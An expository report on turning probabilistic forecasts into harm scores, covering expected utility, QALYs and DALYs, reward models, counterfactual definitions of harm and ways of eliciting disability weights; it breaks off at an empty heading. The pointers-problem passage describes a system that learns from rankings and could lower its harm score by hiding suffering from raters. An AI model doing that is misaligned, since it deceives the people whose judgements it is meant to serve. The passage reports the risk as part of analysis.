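# Scoring predicted futures for harm: from a probability distribution over outcomes to one number learned from human preferences

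## What it means to score a predicted future for harm

Scoring a predicted future for harm means giving a forecast a single number, so that someone can compare it with other forecasts and choose the action likely to do the least damage. A health ministry does this when it weighs a vaccine against a screening programme, and engineers do something similar when they train an AI system to favour some answers over others. The forecast is usually uncertain, since one action may lead to any of several results, and the unlikely results are sometimes the worst. No instrument can directly measure how bad a result is, so the number is based on both a prediction of what may happen and a record of what people say they would rather avoid.

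Several disciplines work on parts of this problem and use different words for the same things, so this report uses the following terms throughout. An *outcome* is one complete way things might turn out, described in enough detail for someone to judge it. A *distribution* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, which decision theorists call a lottery. The *world model* is whatever produces the distribution, such as an epidemiological model or a trained neural network. *Preference data* are recorded human judgements about which of two or more outcomes is best, or how bad an outcome is. The *harm score* is the single number given to an outcome or a distribution, with higher numbers meaning more harm.

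### Four plans and one formula

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, the council must adopt one of four plans. Each death counts as 40 lost years of life, and each year of mild illness counts as losing a fraction *w* of a healthy year.

| Plan | What happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | One named resident dies for certain | 1 × 40 = 40 years |
| B | Each resident runs an independent 1-in-1,000 risk of death | 1,000 × 0.001 × 40 = 40 years |
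| C | There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone dies; otherwise nobody does | 0.001 × 1,000 × 40 = 40 years |
| D | Nobody dies, but everyone is mildly ill for a year | 1,000 × *w* × 1 = 1,000*w* years |

Plans A, B and C tie. Plan D is worse than the others only if 1,000*w* exceeds 40, which means the illness must weigh more than 0.04.

The last column comes from the basic form of the score:

S = Σ p(x) h(x)

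Here x runs over the possible outcomes, p(x) is the probability of outcome x if the council adopts the plan, and h(x) is the harm score of that outcome. S is the *expected harm*. For plan C the sum has two terms, 0.001 × 40,000 and 0.999 × 0. For plan B it has 1,001 terms, one for each possible number of deaths. Under B, the chance of no deaths is about 37 per cent, the chance of exactly one is about the same, and the chance of two or more is about 26 per cent. Whether an average is the right way to combine outcomes of such different probability is disputed, but nearly every alternative is a modified version of this formula.

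Each p(x) is a forecast, and each h(x) is a value judgement. A better study of the illness might change p by showing that only half the town would catch it. A resident who persuades the council that a year of fatigue is worse than it sounds changes h. People who disagree about S may disagree about either p or h, and more epidemiology will not settle a disagreement about how much fatigue matters.

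Each part of the formula can also be read in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, which gives the same formula for utility, where higher numbers are better, explains that the probabilities may be objective chances, someone's degrees of confidence, or the confidence that the evidence warrants. The values may measure what a person prefers, which is the usual reading among decision theorists, or what is objectively better, which is the philosopher John Broome's reading. The arithmetic is the same either way, but the role of the preference data changes. People's considered preferences determine h if the values measure preference, but are evidence about h, and could be wrong, if the values measure what is objectively better.

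### Why a ranking is too little

Suppose the townspeople can only rank outcomes. From best to worst, they rank no harm to anyone, a year of mild illness for everyone, one death, and the death of the whole town. A clerk assigns these outcomes harm scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Plan C then scores 0.001 × 3 = 0.003, while D scores 1 and A scores 2, so C looks by far the safest. A second clerk uses the same ranking but assigns scores of 0, 1, 2 and 1,000,000. Plan C then scores 1,000 and looks by far the worst. Both sets of scores fit the ranking, but the plans' average scores depend on the size of the gaps between outcomes, which the ranking doesn't specify.

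The reversal can also happen with numbers much smaller than a million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Suppose a dry walk without the umbrella has a utility of 10, a dry walk with it 5, and a soaking 0. Taking the umbrella then averages 5 and leaving it averages 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella averages 4 and leaving it averages 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

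The psychologist S. S. Stevens supplied the standard vocabulary for this difficulty. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), he argued that people should use only statistics that stay the same when they swap one legitimate numbering for another. On an *ordinal* scale, any renumbering that keeps the order is legitimate. On the mineral hardness scale, for example, topaz scores 8 and talc 1, which means only that topaz scratches talc. On an *interval* scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal gaps stand for equal differences, but the zero and the unit are conventions. A *ratio* scale, such as length or Kelvin temperature, also has a real zero, so only the unit is a convention. Stevens's table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists the median at the ordinal level and the arithmetic mean only from the interval level upwards.

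Finding the median requires only a ranking of outcomes, but the median can miss a risk of deaths. Plan C's median outcome is that nobody dies, the same as for a town that faces no risk.

An interval scale is enough to compare the expected harms of plans, because replacing every h(x) with a·h(x) + b, where a is positive, doesn't change their order. The probabilities sum to 1, so each plan's expected harm S becomes a·S + b. Saying that one outcome is "twice as harmful" as another requires a ratio scale, which has a fixed zero. For example, 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the Celsius zero is arbitrary. Adding up harm over people or years also requires a fixed zero, because a constant b added to every person-year changes the total more for a plan that covers more person-years. The table above assumes that a year in full health has zero loss.

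### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

We can measure the gaps between outcomes from how a person ranks gambles, but not from how she ranks outcomes that are certain. Frank Ramsey proposed this in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later built a theory on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with holidays, but it works as well with the town. Suppose a resident must choose between a year of mild illness for certain and a gamble in which she dies with some probability and otherwise stays in full health. We adjust the probability until she finds the two equally bad. If that happens at 1 in 1,000, the illness lies one thousandth of the way from full health to death. Plans B and D offer each resident this same choice. If full health scores 0 and her death scores 40, the illness scores 0.04, exactly the threshold at which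 plan D ties with the others. If her death scores 1 instead, the illness scores 0.001, but the plan she should prefer stays the same.

This procedure assumes that she values a gamble at the average of the values she gives its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that this assumption holds if a person's preferences between distributions meet four conditions.

The first is *completeness*, which requires that for any two distributions, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. This is demanding, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether someone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. *Transitivity* requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Suppose, for example, that a person breaks this rule by preferring B to A, C to B, and A to C. If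 she starts with A, she will pay a little to exchange it for B, then a little more to exchange B for C, and more again to exchange C for A, which leaves her with what she started with and less money.

*Continuity* requires that if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is as good as B. It follows that however bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it can be worth taking. Many people say they would accept no risk of death for $10, but the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note. *Independence*, the last condition, requires that mixing two distributions with the same chance of a third does not change their order. If a council prefers plan D to plan A, it should also prefer "a coin toss between D and C" to "a coin toss between A and C". Independence has the most experimental counterexamples of the four conditions.

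Someone whose preferences meet all four conditions ranks distributions as if by the average of some number attached to each outcome. By continuity, each outcome x has a probability q(x) such that x is exactly as good as a gamble with chance q(x) of the worst outcome and the best outcome otherwise. We use q(x) as the harm score. By independence, we can replace each outcome in a distribution with its matching gamble, which leaves a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, with chance Σ p(x) q(x) of the worst. This chance is the distribution's expected harm, and the person prefers distributions where it is smaller. Any other score that represents their preferences in this way is a·q(x) + b for some positive a. The score is therefore on an interval scale, where we are free to choose the zero and the unit, and fixing them is called anchoring.

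The result has two limits that people who use it sometimes overlook. First, it assumes that the odds of each gamble are known, and a world model's probabilities are rarely reliable enough to treat that way. (In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a related theorem that recovers both a person's probabilities and her utilities from her choices.) Second, the result gives each person a separate scale. Two residents may have the same preferences over every gamble, even if one finds the outcomes range from torment to bliss and the other finds they range from bad to slightly less bad. Their preferences don't reveal this difference, so adding harm scores across the town requires a further assumption.

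The theorem's four conditions require preferences to be consistent, not ethical. A man who consistently enjoys the suffering of strangers has a valid utility function, and a harm score fitted to his choices would rank the plans by those preferences. The economist John Quiggin points out (Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*) that von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the numerical differences in their utility had any normative significance. Someone who wants the score to carry moral weight has to argue for that separately, by defending the choice of raters, the questions they are asked and the way the outcomes are described.

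### Two existing practices

Health economists have scored outcomes in this way since the early 1970s, when they introduced the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. They multiply the time a person spends in a state of health by a weight, which is 1 for full health and 0 for being dead, so ten years at a weight of 0.7 make 7 QALYs. The World Bank introduced the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, in 1993 to measure the global burden of disease. DALYs measure health lost rather than gained, by adding the years of life lost to early death to the years lived in ill health, after multiplying the latter by a *disability weight* that runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. One death with 40 years of life expectancy remaining, together with 100 people ill for a year at a weight of 0.1, makes 40 + 10 = 50 DALYs. The expected losses in the table of plans are effectively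 DALYs.

*Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, by Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), reports that only the QALY has a formal derivation from expected utility. The derivation holds under strict conditions: the value of a state of health must not depend on how long it lasts, people must be willing to give up the same proportion of their remaining life for a given improvement however much life remains, and they must be neutral about risk to life years, so that one extra year for certain is worth the same as an even chance of two. Studies that offer people gambles over survival consistently find that they are not risk-neutral. Adding QALYs across people also requires judging that a QALY counts the same whoever gains it. Analysts sometimes convert between QALYs and DALYs by taking the disability weight to be one minus the QALY weight. Turner and colleagues cite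 a Belgian comparison in which the relationship between the two sets of weights was monotonic, meaning it never reversed direction, but not linear. This mismatch is serious for anyone computing averages because, as in the umbrella problem, two scales can rank states in the same order and still lead to opposite choices about a gamble.

The newer practice comes from machine learning. Developers of language models often want a quality that nobody can write down as a formula, so they ask people to compare answers. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter on reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader may well prefer one, though neither is the correct answer. A *reward model* is a neural network that learns from such comparisons to output one number for a text no rater has seen. Developers then train the language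 model to produce texts with high numbers. Reversing the sign of the reward turns it into a harm score. Lambert describes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as the theoretical justification for reducing preferences to a single number, but thinks that the theorem's assumptions are strained in practice. People's preferences drift, even while they label a long series of examples that the method treats as independent, and the visual layout of the options affects which one they choose.

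A reward model of this kind scores a text, but the harm a text does usually comes later, when someone acts on it. Raters make any forecast of that harm in their heads and mix it with their judgement of value, so the model has no separate p and h. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a design that separates the two. A causal model of the world predicts the probable outcomes of each available action, a second component rates those outcomes, and labelled examples adjust the ratings. Soares compares the second component to a program that recognises cats in video, since nobody can specify a cat by hand but a system can learn from labelled pictures. He acknowledges a gap in the comparison. A labeller can be given a picture, but it is much less clear what an outcome is, or in what form anyone could present one for rating.

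## Defining the outcomes and the harm to be measured

Before raters can judge an outcome, someone must decide what to include in its description. The description of plan D, a year of mild illness for everyone, left out whether the illness comes back, who loses a job because of it, and what happens outside the town. Someone must also choose the *baseline*, the state or action to compare an outcome with, because "harm" usually means that someone is worse off than she would otherwise have been. Either choice can change which plan looks worst.

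### What the description includes

In the table, each death counts as 40 years lost, which is all of the resident's remaining life. If the council looks only one year ahead, a death counts as one year lost, and plan D becomes worse than plan A once the illness is given a weight above 0.001, instead of 0.04. A longer horizon includes effects left out of the table, such as relapses ten years later.

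The council must also decide whose welfare counts. The table covers only the health of the people who fall ill or die, so it gives no weight to a widower's grief or to the chickens that the council might cull to stop an outbreak. The council can't use preference data to make this decision, because raters judge only the effects that the description mentions.

The level of detail matters too. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) takes an outcome to be a set of maximally specific possible worlds. The outcome in which the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, for example, contains every possible world in which the tower stands there, however else those worlds differ. "Everyone is mildly ill for a year" is also a set of this kind, and its expected harm is an average over its members:

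h(X) = Σ P(w | X) h(w)

Here w runs over the more detailed outcomes that fit the description X. Suppose that 95 per cent of the residents would have a year of fatigue, with a weight of 0.03, and the other 5 per cent would be too ill to work, with a weight of 0.3. The average weight is 0.0435, which makes plan D worse than the other three. A rater who reads "mild illness" and pictures a typical patient will answer 0.03, which makes plan D appear best. Her answer is reasonable for the case she pictured, but she has in effect supplied her own incorrect forecast of how ill the residents would be.

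A fuller description would correct her, but nobody can read a complete account of a town's year. A workable compromise is to split an outcome only when its parts would get very different scores.

### What makes an outcome bad for someone

Philosophers commonly sort theories of welfare into three families. In one, an outcome is bad for a person only if it makes her feel worse. In another, it is bad for her if it goes against what she wants, even if she never finds out. In the third, things such as health, friendship and knowledge are good for people whatever they feel or want, and losing them is bad. The same outcome can score very differently depending on which theory is used.

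| Outcome | Felt suffering | Frustrated preferences | Lost goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident with 40 years to live dies painlessly in her sleep | None | Large, since she had plans | Large, about 40 years of life |
| A man paralysed in an accident is now content and no longer wishes he could walk | Little or none | None by his present wishes, large by his earlier ones | Large, since he has lost movement and some independence |

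If only felt suffering counts, the harm of a painless death under plan A is the grief of the people left behind. The painless death of the whole town under plan C scores zero, because nobody in the town is left to grieve. A theory that also counts the pleasure people would have had avoids this result.

The paralysed man is a hard case for preference theories because they must specify which of his wishes count. If only present wishes count, people who have learned to expect little will seem unharmed. Theories of lost goods avoid that problem, but someone has to write and defend the list of goods, and many disabled people would dispute that paralysis is in itself a large loss of welfare.

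A DALY calculation belongs in the last column because it counts lost health as harm whether or not the person minds. Preference data can belong in any column, because a rater who answers "which is worse for him?" may have any of the three theories in mind. Two raters with different theories can disagree even if they agree about everything that happened.

### The pointers problem

People care about things in the world, but a harm score is calculated from variables in a model. An epidemiological model has variables for infections, deaths and hospital stays, but probably none for despair. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls the difficulty of connecting what people care about to a model's variables the pointers problem. He argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values are a function of latent variables, things a person believes in but can't observe directly, such as how another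 person feels.

Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows him pictures of two possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. He would prefer the world without it, but unless the system already treats the difference as important enough to point out, he probably won't notice it and will rank the worlds about equally. *the pointers problem distilled*, a short restatement of the essay, adds that a system that optimises such rankings will treat suffering as acceptable as long as people can't see it. Hiding a harm would then lower the harm score as much as preventing it.

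Adding a line about genocide to the description would fix this case, but not the cases no one thought of. A person may also care about something that the world model has no variable for, or that doesn't exist, such as the anger of an ancestor's spirit. Then, even if she answers honestly, it is unclear what the score should measure.

Replacing the world model causes a related problem, which Peter de Blanc described in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). If an agent's goal refers to states in one model, and the agent adopts a better model without those states, its goal is no longer well defined. Suppose a harm score adds 0.04 for each case of a fever, and researchers then discover that the fever is two diseases, one of which does lasting damage. The old score has no entry for either. De Blanc suggested finding a mapping between the two models that makes the effects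 of actions match as closely as possible, then using it to transfer the old values to the new model. The mapping matches states by how they behave, but states that behave alike may still differ in whatever made people care about them.

### What to compare an outcome with

The most widely accepted definition of harm is the *counterfactual comparative account*. On this account, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) bases its formula on this definition, and also discusses several cases where the definition seems to give the wrong answer.

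One of these cases is pre-emption. Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and if she hadn't, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so on the simple account Alice did him no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that we usually want to know the direct effect of Alice's action, leaving aside its effect on Eve. We can calculate this by supposing that Alice doesn't rob Bob and that Eve, as actually happened, doesn't either. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice harmed him.

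It is hard to decide when to hold other people's behaviour fixed. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob. Now suppose that Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. Many people would say that Alice did not harm him. The two cases have the same causal structure, with a bad act preventing a worse one. Richens and colleagues conclude that it is legitimate to ask about either direct harm or total harm, and that people ask different questions in the two cases. We therefore can't use the formula to choose between these questions.

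Failing to benefit someone can also look like harming him. If Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them, he is worse off than if she had given them to him, but few people would say she harmed him. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares a similar case with that of a customer who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, it is natural to say that the customer harmed the waiter, but in a European country where nobody expects a tip, it isn't. The baseline here depends on a social norm, because the customer's action and its effect on the waiter's income are the same in both countries, and only what the waiter could reasonably expect differs.

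The *non-identity problem*, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arises when an action affects who will exist. In one of his examples, a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child and, because she is so young, gives it a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child. Provided the child's life is worth living, it is not worse off than it would otherwise have been, so on the counterfactual account she has not harmed it. The same reasoning applies to large policies. A decision about energy or transport changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two nearly everyone alive may owe their existence to it. A harm score that compares how each person fares under different policies would then count almost no harm to future people, even if their lives were barely worth living.

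A non-comparative account avoids this result. According to Richens and colleagues, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman holds that one harms someone by causing pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death, whatever would have happened otherwise. They object that someone who steals half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, even though being left with half a jackpot is not a bad state.

The philosopher Ben Bradley thinks we should stop looking for a better definition of harm. In a passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, he calls harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and recommends replacing it with better-behaved notions. For a harm score, this would mean rating how bad each outcome is and averaging the ratings, with no baseline. The expected harm in the table of plans is already calculated this way. This approach loses something if it matters how an outcome came about, as well as how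 bad it is.

### Two formal definitions

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a *default action*, such as giving no treatment. For an action a that led to outcome y, the harm is

H(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) · max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}

The sum runs over y*, the outcomes the person might have had under the default action. P(y* | a, y) is the probability that she would have had y*, given what happened to her, and U is her utility, where higher is better. Because of the maximum, a case counts only if the default would have been better for her. Benefit has the mirror-image formula, which counts only cases in which the default would have been worse. To estimate harm before acting, we average H over the outcomes the action might produce.

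Richens and colleagues prove that the two quantities account for the whole difference between an action and the default:

expected utility of a − expected utility of the default = expected benefit − expected harm

Someone who maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between an action and another that does more harm, if it also does the same amount more good. The choice of default makes no difference to her either, since it adds the same constant to every action. The baseline affects the ranking of actions only if harm counts for more than an equal benefit. Richens and colleagues express that preference with a *harm-penalised utility*:

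V = U − λH

The number λ is the agent's harm aversion. When it is 0, V is ordinary utility. When it is 1, the agent accepts an extra unit of expected harm only for at least two extra units of expected benefit.

Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In one of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment and can scale it up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant that penalises the variance of her return never makes the trade. If the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment, because it treats ordinary market losses as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, either makes the trade or scales the investment up, depending on how harm-averse it is.

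In Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the baseline is a *default utility*, d, which is a level of welfare that the person can reasonably expect. An action harms her only if it causes an outcome below that level, and if some alternative would have caused a better one. For an actual outcome o and an alternative o′, the harm is

max{0, min(d, U(o′)) − U(o)}

and the harm of the action is the largest such figure across the alternatives. Suppose Alice's restaurant bill is $100 and the customary tip is $20, but she has only $5 in cash and no other way to tip. If the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, then d is 0.2. Leaving $5 does no harm, because she could not have left more. Leaving $1 does 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 of harm. If she had $30, any tip of $20 or more would do no harm, although $30 would be best for the waiter.

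This definition uses "cause" in a technical sense from Halpern's earlier work. One event can cause another even if the second would have happened anyway, provided the second would not have happened without the first when we hold some other facts as they actually were. This handles pre-emption without a separate formula. But it does not solve the non-identity problem, because the definition still requires an alternative in which the same person does better.

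### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Both papers apply their definitions to a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A doctor can choose between a mild treatment and a risky one. The mild treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom die. The risky treatment cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Under either treatment, 80 per cent of patients survive. Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically prefer the mild treatment. It is less harmful under both papers' definitions, but by different amounts.

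| | Mild treatment | Risky treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80% | 80% |
| Harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment. The mild treatment has no effect on the patients who die after it, so they would have died anyway and it harms none of them. The risky treatment kills 20 per cent of patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so it harms 10 per cent. The mild treatment saves 60 per cent of the half who would have died, or 30 per cent of all patients, while the risky treatment saves 80 per cent of that half, or 40 per cent. Benefit minus harm is 30 per cent for both, which is the rise in survival from 50 to 80 per cent. With survival worth 1 and death 0, the harm-penalised utility is 0.8 for the mild treatment and 0.8 − 0.1λ for the risky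 one, so any harm aversion λ above zero favours the mild treatment.

Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at that of a cured patient, because treatments that can cure the disease exist. The risky treatment kills 20 per cent of patients before the disease could, so they hold that it caused those deaths and harmed all 20 per cent. They then compare the mild treatment, after which 20 per cent also die, with every alternative, including the risky treatment. If the effects of the treatments are independent, the risky treatment would have saved 80 per cent of the patients who die after the mild one, so the mild treatment harmed 16 per cent of all patients. The other 4 per cent would have died whatever the doctor did.

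Their main objection to the rival baseline is that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so seems to do better than one who gives the risky treatment. That is true if the doctor minimises harm and ignores benefit. But Richens and colleagues weigh harm against utility, and treating nobody has a harm-penalised utility of only 0.5. The risky treatment scores higher unless λ is more than 3. The objection is therefore a good reason not to use their harm measure alone, but it is much weaker against the harm-penalised utility.

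Beckers and colleagues also object to default actions in general. A doctor may follow the guidelines and prescribe a medicine that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, she counts as having done no harm, although she clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case, and answer that we should compare the medicine with no treatment to learn whether it was itself harmful. They would use the guidelines as the default for a different question, such as whether a doctor who failed to treat a patient was negligent.

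They have their own objections to the default utility. The mild treatment never leaves a patient worse off than no treatment, and doctors would ordinarily call it less effective than the risky one for some patients, not harmful to them. Medical statistics usually compare the rate of bad results with the rate in a control group, rather than comparing each patient's result with that of the best treatment for that patient. The 16 per cent figure also depends on which treatments are available. If the hospital withdrew the risky treatment, the harm from the mild one would fall from 16 per cent to zero, although the same patients would die after taking it.

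Beckers and colleagues accept that conclusions about harm can depend on which options a model includes. In one of their examples, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and the driver, Bob, is injured. The manufacturer says the only alternative was a much worse collision. Bob says the car could also have alerted him, and he would have steered to safety. If the model includes only the manufacturer's two options, the car harmed Bob, but the harm was arguably justified because the alternative was worse. If the model also includes the alert, and Bob is right about his driving, that justification fails. They argue that the definition is meant to show exactly what the two sides disagree about, not to settle the dispute.

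We think the default action is easier to use in a score that someone must compute before acting, because it requires one comparison and doesn't change when someone thinks of a new option. The default utility is better suited to judging afterwards whether a person got what she was entitled to. (Beckers and colleagues also adjust their measure for the way people treat small probabilities and for harm that falls mainly on one group.)

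### Why outcome data are not enough

A score based only on survival and death can't distinguish the two treatments, because both give the same probabilities of those outcomes. Whatever harm values we assign to survival and death, the expected harm of each treatment is 0.8 × h(survival) + 0.2 × h(death). Replacing the average with another summary of the distribution, such as a tail measure, would still give both treatments the same score.

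A designer could instead penalize a death after the risky treatment more than a death after the mild one. This gives the right answer, but only while the treatments work as they do now. Suppose the manufacturers changed both formulas, so that the treatment we called mild now cures 80 per cent of patients and kills 20 per cent, while the other cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest. The survival rates would be the same as before, so retraining on new data would not change the score, and the treatment that now kills patients would score better.

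Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They call an action *strictly harmful* if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. If a score depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, maximising it can lead to a strictly harmful choice after some change in how actions produce outcomes. The theorem requires only that the outcome, and not just the agent's action, affects the person's welfare. It applies to reward models because they learn scores of this kind. It doesn't show how likely such a change is, so a reward model might work well for years before one occurs.

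A more detailed description of the outcome helps somewhat. If it distinguishes "the treatment killed him" from "the disease killed him", a score can penalise the first more heavily. But the score would then count all of the 20 per cent of patients who die after the risky treatment, including the half who would have died anyway. Identifying that half requires knowing what would have happened to each patient without treatment.

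Richens and colleagues get this information from a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that determine each patient's outcome from the treatment and from unobserved factors, such as genes. To find out what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment, we use the actual outcome to estimate those factors, hold them fixed, and recalculate the outcome with the other treatment. A trial can't check the answer directly, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

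Without such a model, the data give only a range for the harm. Suppose that in a trial 50 per cent of untreated patients survive, and 80 per cent of treated patients do. The 20 per cent who die after treatment might all have died without it, so that it harmed nobody, or they might all have recovered without it, so that it harmed 20 per cent. Both of our treatments would produce these data. We could put the harm of the mild treatment at zero only because we knew that it does nothing when it fails, and the harm of the risky treatment at 10 per cent only because we assumed that it kills patients regardless of whether they would have recovered. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) finds a similar limit for an outside observer of an AI system. The system's behaviour and the results of its decisions can narrow the range of harm that the system expects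 to cause, but generally don't determine a single figure.

The same issue affects the main practical example in *Counterfactual harm*. Richens and colleagues used a model of how patients respond to different doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, which other researchers had fitted to randomised trial data. With a dose of zero as the default, a λ of 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. They calculated that doctors could cut harm by 90 per cent while giving up only 2 per cent of the average improvement in symptoms. But they treated the fitted equation as a correct account of how each patient would have fared at other doses, which the trials could not establish.

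Some statisticians would rather not rely on such unobservable quantities. Beckers and colleagues describe a dispute over the standard rule, which is to treat if the treatment raises average survival. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the rule. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl reply that doctors should also consider how many patients a treatment would kill who would otherwise have lived, and give those deaths extra weight. The standard rule is practical because a trial can measure everything used to apply it, but it ranks our two treatments equally.

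### Harm in a series of decisions

Doctors usually make many decisions about the same patient, and an early one affects which choices come later. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends counterfactual harm to this setting. It begins with four imaginary patients, each of whom has either surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient does worse than she would have with medication. Surgery first and then medication gives a total of 29 and lowers this harm rate to a quarter.

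One approach compares the chosen action at each step with a reference action, which may be fixed in advance or taken from an existing policy. The *harm rate* is the proportion of people in the same state who would do worse under the chosen action than under the reference action. The approach multiplies this rate by a penalty β, subtracts the result from the outcome at each step, and then uses a standard learning method to find the policy with the best long-run total. Choosing β is equivalent to setting a limit on the harm rate and maximising the outcome within it, and a hospital may find such a limit easier to discuss.

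Their formula makes the missing causal knowledge explicit. If outcomes under both actions follow a normal distribution, the harm rate is

Φ((r′ − r) / σ), where σ² = s² + s′² − 2ρss′

Here r and s are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the chosen action, r′ and s′ are the same quantities for the reference action, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The correlation ρ measures how far people who would do well under one action would also do well under the other. Suppose the chosen action is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is then about 24 per cent if ρ is 0, 16 per cent if it is 0.5 and 1 per cent if it is 0.9. We cannot determine ρ from outcome data, however much we collect, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

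They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four possible drug combinations. A policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27 per cent. With the assumed correlation ρ at 0 and β at 5, their method reduced the harm rate to 8 per cent and the average outcome to 5.11, a loss of about 16 per cent. Results were similar at other values of ρ. This is weak evidence that the method is robust to a wrong guess about the correlation, because the table gives the policy that ignored harm the same harm rate at every ρ, and under the formula that rate should vary.

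The harm rate also covers only the immediate outcome of each step. An operation counts as harmful if it makes a patient worse this month, even if she is then healthier for the next ten years, while a drug that brings relief now and slowly damages her liver doesn't count as harmful when the doctor prescribes it. The damage lowers her later outcomes, and so the policy's total, but the later harm rates don't count it either, because each compares two actions for a patient whose liver is already damaged. To count the damage as harm, the doctor would have to compare the patient's whole future on the drug with her whole future without it.

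## Asking people how bad outcomes are

Once the council has described plan D and chosen a baseline, it still needs someone to judge how bad a year of mild illness is. Plan D is the least harmful of the four if the disability weight for that illness is below 0.04, and the most harmful if it is above. Researchers can ask people for this weight in several ways. Each relies on an assumption about how people answer, and the methods often give different weights.

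### Ratings, gambles and years of life

The simplest method is a *rating scale*, also called a visual analogue scale. The respondent sees a line and marks how good or bad a state of health is. Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, used a scale from 0, the worst imaginable health, to 100, the best, and asked respondents to rate being dead on the same scale. They then calculated

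utility = (rating of the state − rating of being dead) / (100 − rating of being dead)

where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. The disability weight is 1 minus the utility. Someone who puts the illness at 91 and being dead at 10 gives it a utility of 81/90 = 0.9, so its weight is 0.1. The formula assumes that equal distances on the line stand for equal differences in badness. But a mark on a line costs the respondent nothing, and she may simply spread the states out to fill the space.

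The *standard gamble* is an interview version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern procedure. The interviewer asks the respondent whether she would rather live in a given state for the rest of her life or have a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills her immediately. The interviewer changes p until she finds the two equally good. Her utility for the state is then p and its weight is 1 − p, so an answer of 95 per cent gives a weight of 0.05. Like the original procedure, this assumes that she values a gamble at the average of its results. Ock and colleagues changed p in steps of five percentage points, which is too coarse for plan D because no single answer could give a weight between 0 and 0.05.

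*Time trade-off* replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. *Trading people versus trading time* asked people to imagine two 30-year-old friends, one who would live 50 more years with paraplegia and one who would live fewer years in perfect health. The utility is t/T, where t is the number of healthy years the respondent finds as good as T years in the worse state. If 40 healthy years are as good as 50 with paraplegia, the utility is 0.8 and the weight is 0.2.

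The formula assumes that every year counts equally, and that a state is no worse per year if it lasts longer. A person who cares less about distant years gives up the last ones more readily, which makes the weight too high. Loss aversion makes the weight too low, because people are reluctant to give up years they already have. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, start from the suggestion that time trade-off utilities are too high, which means the weights are too low. For that to be true, loss aversion would need to have the larger effect. The task also has several versions. According to Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013), in *Time trade-off*, researchers have not agreed on which is best, and the values from different versions are not comparable.

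### Trading numbers of people

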